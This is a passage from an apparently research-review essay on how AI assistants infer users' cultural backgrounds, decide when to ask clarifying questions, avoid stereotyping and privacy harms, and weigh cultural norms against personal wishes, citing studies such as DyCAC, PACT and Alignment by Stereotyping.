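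At each turn, a language model proposes several countries and gives each of them two ratings. One, π, is how plausible it is that the speaker comes from there. The other, ℓ, is how natural the message would be for someone from there. Multiplying them gives the country's weight:

$$q_i = \frac{\pi_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\ell_j}$$

The system drops countries with low weights and averages the scores *h* of the rest. It then mixes in a second set of scores, *s*, which the model assigns directly to the speaker's style:

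$$c = (1-\lambda)\sum_i q_i h_i + \lambda s$$

Suppose two countries remain, with invented individualism scores of 90 and 30 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their weighted average is 75. If the speaker's own style scores 45 and counts equally with that average, the result is 60. The system would frame choices around personal benefit if the result were above 65. Because 60 falls in the middle band, the system balances personal benefit against the relationship.

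DyCAC raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 3.56 to 3.80 on SOTOPIA, a test in which models play characters with social goals, with GPT-4o as the judge. Removing the cultural part lowered the score to 3.61, but removing the system's memory lowered it almost as much. On CEDAR, a seven-language test of what emotion a situation would evoke in a given culture, Gemma 3 12B improved from 31.4 to 41.9 on text questions.

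Most of that gain didn't depend on mixing countries. A version that used only the most likely country scored 41.2. Across two models and both parts of CEDAR, the mixture scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher than the single-country version. Even this difference is hard to attribute to the mixture, because the single-country version also lacked the direct reading of the speaker's style.

The bigger weakness is that the system relies on Hofstede's country scores, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge capture broad national differences and miss subcultures. The system can also mistake a change of tactics for a change of culture. In one example, two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other. When one points out that "one goes free", the system's estimate moves toward the profile of the United States, and when they discuss cooperation, it moves toward collectivist profiles, even though people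 everywhere bargain before they cooperate. In 70 percent of the SOTOPIA conversations, the leading country changed more than twice, which makes little sense as an estimate of anyone's background.

The weights may still be useful as a rough description of tone, though reading style directly could provide that without weighting countries. An assistant should revise its guess when a new cue arrives, but a good estimate of a fact, such as which country the oven is in, should settle as evidence accumulates.

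### Guessing, asking or giving several answers

Even with a good estimate of the user's cultural setting, the assistant has to decide whether to act on it. In its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) recommends weighing the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume the city in New York and offer to switch if the user meant another one. If someone asks for the roster of the Giants, it should ask which team, unless it remembers which one the user supports.

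Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this weighing into a calculation. Their system simulates how a user might answer a question, estimates how much better its response would then be, and subtracts the cost of asking. It asks only if the result beats answering at once. When the user's reply would remove all doubt, the rule comes down to asking if

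$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the best guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of that mistake and *c* is the cost of the question.

In the vadai example, suppose Fahrenheit has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and asking the user causes 1 point of annoyance. A wrong temperature might cause only 3 points, because a cook with a Celsius oven will notice that the dial doesn't go up to 350. The expected annoyance from guessing is then 0.9 points, slightly less than from asking. Writing "180°C (350°F)" is better than either guessing or asking.

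Suppose a user asks what to wear to the funeral of a colleague's father. Black suits many Christian funerals but would be wrong at many Hindu ones, where mourners wear white. A mistake could hurt a grieving family, and she can't undo it once she has arrived. If that mistake is 100 times as bad as asking her an extra question, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 percent. It should ask about the dead man's family, because their customs decide what she should wear, and even a correct guess about her own origin wouldn't help.

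Giving several answers works when they are few and short and the user can tell which one applies. A cook can look at her dial, and a colleague may know the family's religion. This approach works less well for advice on what to say to the widow, because three sets of customs would fill a page and the user might still pick the wrong one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that developers tell the model either to ask one to three precise questions or to present two or three interpretations with labeled assumptions.

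Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for corrections. If a user can easily object to a bad answer, answering first is often as good as asking. In simulated household tasks, their system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Those tasks had nothing to do with culture, though, and cultural mistakes can be harder to correct. Someone who asks about funeral customs probably doesn't know them, so she can't spot an error in the answer.

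Current models tend to ask too few clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given an incomplete question often commit to one interpretation. When prompted to ask, they either do so every time or ask something too vague to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. More reasoning may therefore help an assistant use the available cues without making it more likely to ask about missing ones.

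*PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) tested a more selective approach to drafting replies to messages. The system marks each relevant fact as observed, inferred or unknown, and asks at most one question, only if the answer could change the reply. Nine native Chinese speakers ranked its replies first in 51 percent of their judgments. Replies from the same model with a general instruction about relationship, channel and tone came first in 33 percent, and those with no such help in 16 percent. Three native Japanese speakers showed no significant preference, but the study could hardly have detected one with so few people. The missing facts are often things like who else will read the message or whether a deadline can move, which can determine how direct a reply should be even between two people from the same town.

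### The privacy of an inferred background

A correct guess can reveal something the user never chose to tell the assistant. In CAPRI, a single name, postcode or date format was usually enough to identify a country. Religion can be just as easy to infer, for example from a request for recipes for breaking a fast. The European Union's data protection regulation includes ethnic origin and religious belief among the data it protects most strictly. An employer who can read a work account, or a relative who shares the user's tablet, might learn the user's ethnicity or religion from an assistant's notes.

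Step-by-step reasoning, the remedy that worked best in CAPRI, adds to this risk because it puts the guess into words. In one example, the model writes that Zhang Wei is a Chinese name, infers that the user is from China and chooses kilometers per hour. If the company stores that reasoning, it has a written guess about the user's origin that could be wrong, since Zhang Wei may well have grown up in Ohio. DyCAC goes further by rating possible countries of origin after every message, based partly on how the person talks. Neither study surveyed people on whether they would accept such guesses.

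*NORMCRAFT* (2026), a system in which one model supplies another with cultural background, takes the strict approach. Its instructions for social questions include "Do not infer cultural identities from names or language." This rule excludes some useful evidence, but less than it seems to, because an assistant can still answer an Assamese message in Assamese without inferring anything about who wrote it.

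The assistant can often avoid the sensitive inference by working out only what the task requires. To convert a recipe, it needs to know which temperature scale the oven has, so it can remember "uses Celsius" instead of "Indian". To plan a dinner, it can ask what foods the user avoids, which covers religion, allergies and taste without making the user give the reason.

The answer sometimes depends on the user's religion, and then the wording matters. An assistant that begins "Since you are Muslim" lets the user correct a wrong guess, but it also puts the guess on a screen that other people may see. The assistant can give the same advice by saying "If you're fasting, eat before dawn", which lets the user choose whether to confirm the guess.

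## When adaptation turns into stereotyping

An assistant can guess a user's background correctly and still be wrong about the user's views. Suppose half the people in a country would rate the acceptability of divorce at 2 on a ten-point scale and the other half would rate it at 8. A model that answers 5 for everyone matches the national average but is three points off for each person. It would still get a perfect score on a cultural alignment measure that compares only averages.

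Stereotyping means answering a person as if they held the typical views of a group, whatever they have said. It makes the assistant less accurate about individuals, because it uses the group's answer instead of what it could have worked out about the user. An older definition, from the psychologist Gordon Allport, describes a stereotype as an "exaggerated belief" about a category, and *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) starts from that definition. Ignoring individual differences and exaggerating group differences are separate faults, because a model could accurately predict how Jordanians differ from Finns on average and still treat all Jordanians alike.

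A problem much like the one in the divorce example can appear with real survey data. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 European Social Survey questions as real participants from 30 countries. When Qwen2.5-7B was given only a participant's gender and age, its country averages were uncorrelated with the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. But within each country, the model's answers hardly correlated with those of the people it was simulating (0.028), even when it was given 20 facts about each of them. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so those facts had some predictive value. Part of the failure came from the format, since most questions gave a range such as 0 to 10 without labelling the ends. Adding labels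 raised the individual correlation on a set of 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079, which is still very low.

### The pull toward the group average

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in seven models, including GPT-5.1. They had each model answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey for each of 1,000 survey participants, under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the user. In the second, it received a profile with facts such as age, education, occupation, continent and social class. In the third, it instead received a conversation about careers or investments in which the user mentioned such facts in passing. For example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages based on the participants' profiles.

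The study has two main measures. Agreement is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all users. The other measure is the share of users whom the model pulls toward their group. The group's typical answers, *g*, are the medians for everyone who shares an attribute, such as an age bracket. If *m* stands for the model's answers and *h* for the person's, a user counts as pulled when

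$$\lVert m - g \rVert < \lVert h - g \rVert$$

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. In other words, the model's answers are more typical of the group than the person's own answers are. Zhong and colleagues call this share the homogenization rate, though it describes a model's answers and not any change in its users.

Suppose a survey has two questions, both on ten-point scales, and the group's medians are 5 and 5. A woman in the group answers 8 and 2, so her distance from the group is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. If the model answers 6 and 4 for her, its distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and she counts as pulled. The agreement is still a perfect 1, because correlation ignores how strongly she feels and the model's two answers are in the right order. If the model answered 1 and 9 instead, its distance would be about 5.7, and she would not count as pulled even though its answers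 reverse her views. The measure uses only distances from the group, so it doesn't show how close the model's answers are to hers.

These are the results for four of the models, with the agreement after a conversation given separately for careers and investments:

| Model | Agreement, no information | Agreement, profile | Agreement, conversation | Pulled, profile | Pulled, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
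| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Zhong and colleagues set a human baseline by comparing each person with others from the same group. Another member's answers were closer to the group's medians than the person's own about 50 percent of the time, as expected by chance. When GPT-5.1 was given a profile, its agreement with users rose slightly, but its answers were closer to the group's medians than the user's own for 80.8 percent of users. When it was given a conversation, that share fell to 32.4 percent. Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversation partly undoes the stereotyping because it provides evidence about the individual alongside the demographic facts.

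The agreement figures make this doubtful. After a conversation, GPT-5.1 agreed with users less than when it had no information about them. Its answers had moved away from the group's without becoming more like the person's. The same happened with DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to the group and kept most of its agreement with users. The models were also told to personalize the answer when given a profile but to adopt the user's perspective when given a conversation, and this difference alone could change the answers.

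Conversation length also had a strange effect. When the researchers cut the career conversations to three turns, GPT-5.1 pulled 80.5 percent of users toward their group, but with all five turns it pulled only 23.6 percent. They also tested four models on 80 real conversations, and three of the models moved significantly away from the group averages. This test also measured distance from the group rather than accuracy about the person.

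### When the average is a sensible guess

If an assistant knows very little about someone, the group average may be the best guess it can make. Suppose the answers in a group have a variance of σ². Giving everyone the group's mean produces an average squared error of σ². Giving each person the answer *h′* of a random other member preserves all the group's variety, but the error is twice as large:

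$$E\left[(h - h')^2\right] = 2\sigma^2$$

On the pull measure, the random method would match the human baseline of 50 percent and the better guess would score close to 100. A model that copied everyone's answers perfectly would score 0, because it would be exactly as far from the group as each person is. So 50 percent is not a sensible target, and a high score indicates stereotyping only if the model had better evidence about the person than an age, a job and a continent, and didn't use it.

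The best reply to this objection is the result for Qwen2.5-7B. The profile lowered this model's agreement from 0.599 to 0.550, yet still pulled 69.4 percent of users toward their group. If the model had moved toward the group because group membership is informative, its agreement should have risen. But this is one small model, and the pull may not have much to do with the groups. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and checked whether the pull toward people's real groups was stronger than toward the shuffled ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was clearly stronger for only three of the six attributes. It was clearly stronger for all six in five other models, including GPT-5.1, and in all five the profile raised agreement, as a sensible guess would.

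*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) more directly tests how well models guess people's answers from their demographics. It compares four models with a lookup table, built from half the participants in a survey, that gives the most common answer among people with the same combination of demographic traits. The table and the models were each used to predict the answers of other participants. On American social attitudes, the best models roughly tied with the table, at about 59 percent correct. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 27.7 percent of the time.

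The table had an advantage because it came from the same survey, but it shows how well a guess based on the group can do. The models fell well short of that, so their estimates of the typical answer must often have been wrong. Guessing the average is defensible in principle, but not when the model has the average wrong.

### Exaggerated and invented differences

Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly group membership determines answers. They used a statistic called eta squared, which is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups:

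$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10 percent among Americans and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers.

This measure can also penalize a sensible guess. The lookup table gives the same answer for everyone with the same demographic facts. If politics were the only fact, all the variation would lie between groups and eta squared would be 1, even if the table had every group's usual answer right. A high figure can therefore mean that a model exaggerates the differences between groups or understates the differences within them. This may be why Eriksson and colleagues found that models make societies look less than half as different as they are,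 since a model can place two countries too close together and still treat everyone in each country alike.

Zhong and colleagues' figures show that a model can make people within a group too alike without exaggerating the differences between groups. When given profiles, GPT-5.1 produced answers that varied only 55 percent as much within groups as people's real answers, but the differences between groups were about the right size (95 percent of the real ones). Qwen2.5-72B's answers were equally uniform within groups and also exaggerated the differences between groups by 46 percent, so only Qwen2.5-72B fits Allport's definition of stereotyping.

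Models can also invent differences between groups that hardly differ. Zhao and colleagues showed people abstract art and inkblots, which have no agreed meaning, and asked what they saw. Other participants predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would see. GPT-4o mini then guessed from the words alone which party each description came from or was meant to represent. For people's own descriptions, it was right 49.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. It was right 65.0 percent of the time for people's predictions and 90.4 percent for its own. A Llama model also sorted GPT-4o mini's predictions correctly 83.8 percent of the time, so GPT-4o mini was not simply recognizing its own stereotypes. People exaggerated a difference that was close to zero, and the model exaggerated it far more. However, the task invites exaggeration because it asks how two groups differ.

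A profile can have a similar effect even when the task doesn't ask about differences. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive Reddit comments were, with and without a description of the person whose ratings they should match. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the overall average. Telling post-trained models that the annotator was Black raised their ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times the actual difference. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. In both cases, the models matched the group's ratings better without a profile.

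Occhipinti and colleagues suspect post-training is the cause, because profiles generally helped the base versions of the same models. But the base models' ratings started too high, and most profiles lowered them, so the improvement doesn't show that the base models understood the groups any better.

### Which subgroups a persona represents worst

National averages also hide differences between groups within a country. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reproduce these differences, using data from the 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey. They told models to answer as a typical Singaporean with certain traits, such as being Chinese and Buddhist, and counted how often the models picked that subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1 did so 57.4 percent of the time, and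 seven smaller open models averaged 45.0 percent.

When Tan and colleagues divided people by age and ethnicity, the open models scored lowest on Malays aged 35 to 44 (38.1 percent), Malays aged 55 to 64 (39.7 percent) and Indians aged 35 to 44 (40.7 percent). They scored highest on Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24 (48.9 percent) and 25 to 34 (48.5 percent). Ethnicity doesn't explain all of this, because the scores for Malays, Indians and Chinese aged 45 to 54 were within one percentage point of each other. Some of the minority subgroups are also very small. With only 41 Malays aged 35 to 44, chance could easily decide which answer was the most common, which makes the "correct" answer harder to predict.

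Fine-tuning the open models on the answers of some subgroups raised their accuracy on other combinations of traits by an average of 17.4 percentage points. Tan and colleagues warn that it also widened the disparity between subgroups in the size of the errors, but this is true only in relative terms. Average error fell for every subgroup by age and ethnicity, with the largest dropping from 0.313 to 0.215 of the scale and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. The gap between the largest and smallest shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26 to 33 percent of the largest error.

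A model could score perfectly on this test and still stereotype many people. If 40 percent of Malay women choose the most common answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer is wrong about the other 60 percent.

### Personalization, personas and forecasting

The Singapore prompts have a model play a person, which is a different task from helping that person. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt. In personalization, the user says "I am from Jordan." In a persona prompt, the model has to answer as if it were from Jordan. In forecasting, it has to predict how someone from Jordan would answer.

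The study covers 13 combinations of country and language. Its score is the amount by which a prompt brings a model's answers closer to the country's, compared with the same question in English without any country:

$$\text{gain} = d(\text{plain answer}, \text{survey}) - d(\text{prompted answer}, \text{survey})$$

The distances *d* run from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 started about 0.34 away from the survey answers. Personalization brought it only 0.007 closer, a persona 0.031 and forecasting 0.073. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also improved most with forecasting, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 0.018 or 0.019 with each method. The improvements were largest on religion and generally small on trust in institutions. They were also larger for countries such as Jordan and Egypt than for Britain, Canada and the United States, so the models seem to reproduce broad contrasts better than fine ones.

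GPT-5.4 evidently didn't use all the information it had about national opinion when a user just said where they were from. This isn't obviously a fault. A researcher who asks for a forecast wants the typical Jordanian view, so giving it isn't stereotyping, but a Jordanian who mentions his country while asking for advice hasn't asked what most Jordanians think. A higher personalization score could mean that an assistant's answers fit its users better or that they rely on more assumptions about them, because the score compares the answers with the typical views in a user's country, not with the user's own views.

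Personalization moved GPT-5.4's answers an average of 0.166 away from the plain English ones, but only 0.007 closer to the survey. Most of the change therefore didn't bring the answers closer to those people in the country gave, and as far as anyone can tell, it didn't help the user either.

### What users say about themselves

A user should be able to correct a wrong assumption by stating the facts. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether this works in three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In the hardest conversations, the simulated user stated an identity, then spent six rounds asking about things stereotypically associated with another group, such as a man asking about clothing design. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from a model's internal activity which group the model associated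 with the user.

The models usually retained what users had said about themselves, but the probe showed that Llama assigned some users the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Stereotypes influenced Gemma more. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe picked the stereotyped group 56 to 74 percent of the time and the stated group only 24 to 39 percent.

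The models' visible answers changed less. They rarely named the stereotyped group when the user asked directly, "What is my gender?" The stereotype showed up more in answers to indirect requests, such as for books about people from the user's background, where Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in an extra 8 to 26 percent of answers. A user who asks the assistant outright may therefore be reassured even though the stereotype still affects its recommendations.

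These conversations are artificial, since hardly anyone makes six stereotyped requests in a row. Most of the stereotypes are American, and the models are small and fairly old. The experiment shows that a stereotype can override a plain statement, but not how often this happens to real users of current assistants.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by steering the model's activations toward the identity the user had stated. When the user had not stated an identity, they steered toward "no information" instead, but the answers to indirect requests then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this harder case, in which a model adapts to hints such as slang or a mention of Kwanzaa. It identifies an internal signal that tracks how far the recommendations shift, and uses it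 to suppress the shift.

Once an assistant knows a person's views, demographic facts may add very little. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), models simulated people in 12 countries from written descriptions of their values. Removing the demographic facts lowered accuracy only from 90.78 to 90.54 percent.

An experiment by Zhong and colleagues seems to point the other way. When they added statements based on each person's survey answers, such as "this user is skeptical of government," to GPT-5.1's profiles, the share of users the model pulled toward their group rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. They suggest that the model treated the statements as further signs of group membership. But the pull measure can rise even when answers become more accurate. This would happen if the model's answers for the woman who answered 8 and 2 went from 1 and 9 to 6 and 4. The two results may therefore be compatible.

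Accuracy may therefore be a second reason, besides privacy, for an assistant to remember what a woman has said she wants instead of her nationality, even if her family expects something different of her.

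## When a cultural norm and a user's own wishes conflict

An assistant that remembers what a user wants still has to decide how much her wishes count when the people around her expect something else.

Suppose a guest with swollen feet is going to dinner at a house where everyone leaves their shoes at the door, and she asks an AI assistant whether she can keep hers on. The floor belongs to the hosts, but going without shoes would cause her some discomfort. The assistant should tell her that the hosts will probably mind, and suggest that she bring clean indoor shoes or message them beforehand, which would leave little conflict between their custom and her wishes.

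A user doesn't want to marry the man her family has chosen, and her parents have already started planning the wedding. There is no easy compromise here. She would have to live in the marriage, so the assistant should treat the decision as hers and help with what she asks, which is probably how to tell her parents. It should also take seriously what she might lose by refusing, such as her home or contact with her sisters, and ask whether she would be safe if she refused openly.

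A third user grew up in London with parents from Bangladesh and has a job offer in Edinburgh. Her parents expect her to live at home until she marries, and she half agrees with them. Telling her to follow her own wishes would be useless, because she wants both to go and to stay. The assistant could ask what she would miss most in each case, and whether her parents might accept an arrangement such as her coming home every other weekend.

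### The PACT study

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests how models handle conflicts like the guest's. Its test, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), uses 6,640 customs from two existing collections, NormAd (short stories about etiquette) and CultureAtlas (based on Wikipedia). For each custom, GPT-4o wrote a conflicting preference that a reasonable person might have. For example, at an Indian dinner where guests wait for the host to begin, the preference is to start eating while the food is hot.

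Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country determines the custom. The researchers varied whether the actor came from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one, and gave both people an age group and a gender. This produced 48 variants of each custom, or 318,720 cases. Each case then has three versions, in which only the actor, only the receiver or both of them would rather ignore the custom. The model has to choose between following the culture and allowing the preference. These are the shares of answers that allowed the preference:

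| Model | CultureAtlas | NormAd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 24% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 1% |

Borah and colleagues class Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen as favoring the norm, Llama and GPT as favoring the preference, and OLMo as mixed. These labels are relative, since by these figures even Llama and GPT chose the norm most of the time. In a separate comparison of prompts with and without age and gender, Llama allowed the preference 74 to 78 percent of the time, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Llama allowed the preference most often and Mistral least often in both sets of results, so the ends of the ranking are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Most of these models are small, but larger versions of the five open ones allowed the preference no more than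 29 percent of the time.

The larger models allowed the preference in 1.9 percent of cases when only the actor wanted to depart from the custom, and in 26.2 percent when both people did. So if a guest wants to keep her shoes on and the host would prefer that too, these models would still usually tell her to take them off. The main models allowed preferences based on health, safety or privacy no more often than those based on convenience (23.5 and 24.4 percent), although serious reasons may also come up more often where the custom is serious.

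The country shifted the models' answers by 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. Models allowed more personal choice in Western and Latin American settings and less in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and strictest about Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Models were also stricter with locals than with foreigners in the same country. Some of this could be accurate, because customs are more binding in some places. The collections also don't contain the same customs for every country. Even so, the models give the same wish less weight in some countries than in others.

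Post-training had no consistent effect. It made Llama much more likely to allow preferences, but made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to defer to custom. Telling the models to balance norms and preferences changed most of their rates by only about one percentage point.

### How far people agree about their own customs

Borah and colleagues also gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States seven scenarios each, from a set of 63. The participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. On average, about 80 percent chose the more common answer for scenarios set in their own country, compared with about 90 percent for scenarios set in other countries. When a Brazilian host offers coffee late in the day, for instance, 80 percent of the Brazilians thought that accepting was appropriate, but only 20 percent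 said they would accept. Such figures for single scenarios mean little, because only four or five people from each country answered each one.

The researchers suggest that people see more variety within their own group than in others. Another possible explanation is that the survey's instructions told participants which option followed the local custom, so someone who knew nothing about Afghanistan could go along with it. All the participants from distant countries said they would take off their shoes in an Afghan home, but they may have been acting more from politeness than from any knowledge of how Afghans see the matter. Whatever the explanation, a model that treats a country's norm as settled will often take sides in a local disagreement.

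Borah and colleagues then tested whether models can tell which customs people disagree about. If *h* is the share of people who chose the custom in a scenario, their agreement is

$$u = \max(h,\ 1-h)$$

Agreement is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0.5 when they split evenly. The researchers calculated the same figure for each model by having it answer as people of different countries, ages and genders. Across scenarios, the highest correlation between a model's agreement and people's was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Each scenario had so few people that the human figures are noisy, which lowers the correlation however good the model is. Even so, when a model often picked the majority's answer, its agreement figure still gave little indication of when that majority was narrow.

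### Etiquette and life decisions

Models look deferential in PACT, but Jeripity Venkata's audit of personal dilemmas found them strongly individualist. In one of the audit's ten dilemmas, which is almost identical to the second example above, the family has found an educated, respected match, but the user feels no connection, and the family says feelings grow after commitment. The audit's comparison with national surveys is unreliable, but the ratings of the advice can be recovered from its figures. On a scale where 5 is strongly individualist, the advice averaged about 4.2 on the arranged marriage and only about 3.1 on whether to contradict a manager.

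The two studies are therefore compatible if models defer to custom on manners and at work but favor the individual in private life. That would be sensible, since a choice of spouse matters far more to the user than a pair of shoes. However, the studies also used different models and formats. PACT stated the custom and forced a choice between two options, while the audit mostly let larger assistants write freely. Neither study put both kinds of question to the same model in the same format.

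### The argument for deferring to local norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, make a detailed case for fitting AI systems to the norms of the community they work in. Its main steps are:

1. Moral disagreement lasts. More education, information and time to talk do not remove it, so there is no single set of values that everyone would eventually accept.
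2. People who disagree manage to live together through conventions, norms and institutions, which can work even when many participants dislike them.
3. Members of a community often can't tell which of their customs keep cooperation going and which are arbitrary.
4. A system trained on one community's norms will seem rude or even hostile in another. If it has enough influence, it can erode trust and provoke resistance.
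5. A system should therefore follow the norms of its setting, and communities should be able to adjust those norms.

The argument works well for the shoes. The guest doesn't need to know why her hosts care about their floor, and a lecture on hygiene from the assistant wouldn't help her. The third step also gives outsiders a reason to be modest. Someone who advises a Japanese employee to contradict his boss openly may not know what indirect disagreement achieves in that office.

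The problem is in the second step. Leibo and colleagues themselves observe that a norm can survive through coercion, inertia or the interests of powerful people, while others only pretend to agree. If so, people's adherence to a custom is poor evidence that it serves them. The woman who doesn't want the match may have been to fifty weddings without knowing how many of the brides were willing. A model trained on written descriptions of such weddings lacks that information too, and advising her to accept would add to the pressure that keeps the custom going.

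Leibo and colleagues reply that their view doesn't mean "anything goes". They would keep widely shared rules of procedure and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, which they regard as practical protections for coexistence rather than timeless truths. These protections rule out atrocities but give little guidance on an unwanted engagement. An earlier statement of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), lets users personalize an assistant's norms "within limits imposed by norms and larger scale actors". Whether the woman can get different advice could then depend on the people she disagrees with.

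Developers can also build in deference to cultural norms without arguing for it. *The Culture Within* includes instructions for writing answers that begin with the situation, then state what people in the country value, what they therefore expect, and what the person should do. The recommendation "must follow from the value and the norm", and the four steps leave out what the person wants. Such answers are useful for testing whether a model can reason from a norm, but a model trained on them to give advice would learn to side with the family.

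### The argument for putting the individual first

The opposite case is more familiar, though researchers on culture in AI rarely spell it out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The user asked for the advice and will usually have to live with the result.
2. What she says about herself is better evidence of what suits her than what people in her country typically do. Models already tend to pull users toward group averages.
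3. A common practice is not automatically an obligation, and it may discriminate against her.
4. The assistant should therefore tell her honestly what others expect and how they may react, and then help with her own choice, unless it would harm someone else.

*NORMCRAFT* comes close to this position, although it presents a system that generates cultural norms. It says users should be able to contest a norm and decline advice based on it. When expectations conflict with a user's expressed needs, it says individual agency and protection from harm should guide the answer.

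One serious objection is that the assistant hears only the user's side. The guest may describe her hosts as fussy and the daughter her father as a tyrant, and neither the hosts nor the father can answer. An assistant that always puts its user first can easily agree with whatever the user says. The fourth premise helps only if the assistant is honest about the likely consequences, including those for other people, even when the user would rather not hear them.

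Another objection is that individual choice is itself a Western value, so a rule that puts the individual first only presents a Western default as a principle. The audit offers some support. One of its judging models also rated how strongly the advice favored personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5, with little variation between the three assistants. Even asking "What do you want?" assumes that people form their wishes individually, when in some families they work out together what they want.

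The objection is a weak reason, though, to override a wish that someone has clearly stated. The woman who refuses the match belongs to her culture as much as her parents do, and calling her refusal Western lets her parents alone decide what their culture is. People's answers in PACT also don't divide simply between the West and the rest. Brazilians said they would follow their own preference 42 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for South Africans, 24 percent for both Indians and Britons, and 23 percent for Americans. The questions were about etiquette, so the figures don't measure individualism in general.

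Respect for individual choice is compatible with a life organized around the family. If a man wants his parents to find him a wife, an assistant that takes his wishes seriously will help him tell them what he is looking for.

### When someone else bears the cost

Both arguments assume that the norm conflicts with the user's wishes. Suppose instead that a father asks how to get his daughter to accept the husband he has chosen for her. The norm and his wishes agree, so an assistant that simply followed either one would help him. His daughter has the most to lose, but she isn't part of the conversation. The assistant can help him explain why he likes the match and find out what she thinks, but it shouldn't help him deceive or threaten her.

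The harm can also fall on people outside the family. In another of the audit's dilemmas, the user discovers that a close relative is doing serious, continuing harm to outsiders, and reporting it would shame the whole family. Staying silent would go against the victims' wishes, even if the user and everyone at home preferred it.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) tries to solve this kind of problem with a fixed minimum. It argues that people's preferences can damage a society even when they are coherent and locally legitimate. An AI system should therefore always be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and adapt to local preferences only in surface conventions and in value trade-offs that respect this minimum. Taking off one's shoes is clearly a surface convention. The father's request is harder, because he could pressure his daughter without a single false statement,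 and the law may not protect her everywhere. (What governments may require of an assistant is a separate question.)

*NORMCRAFT*'s "protection from harm" covers the daughter better, but her father may sincerely believe that staying unmarried would harm her more. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets a more specific standard for marriage. It requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so families may suggest a match but not impose one. Most conflicts between norms and wishes have no standard this clear.

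### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers who don't want a model to favor one set of values often say it should be pluralistic. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the word, and these lead to quite different answers in the three opening examples.

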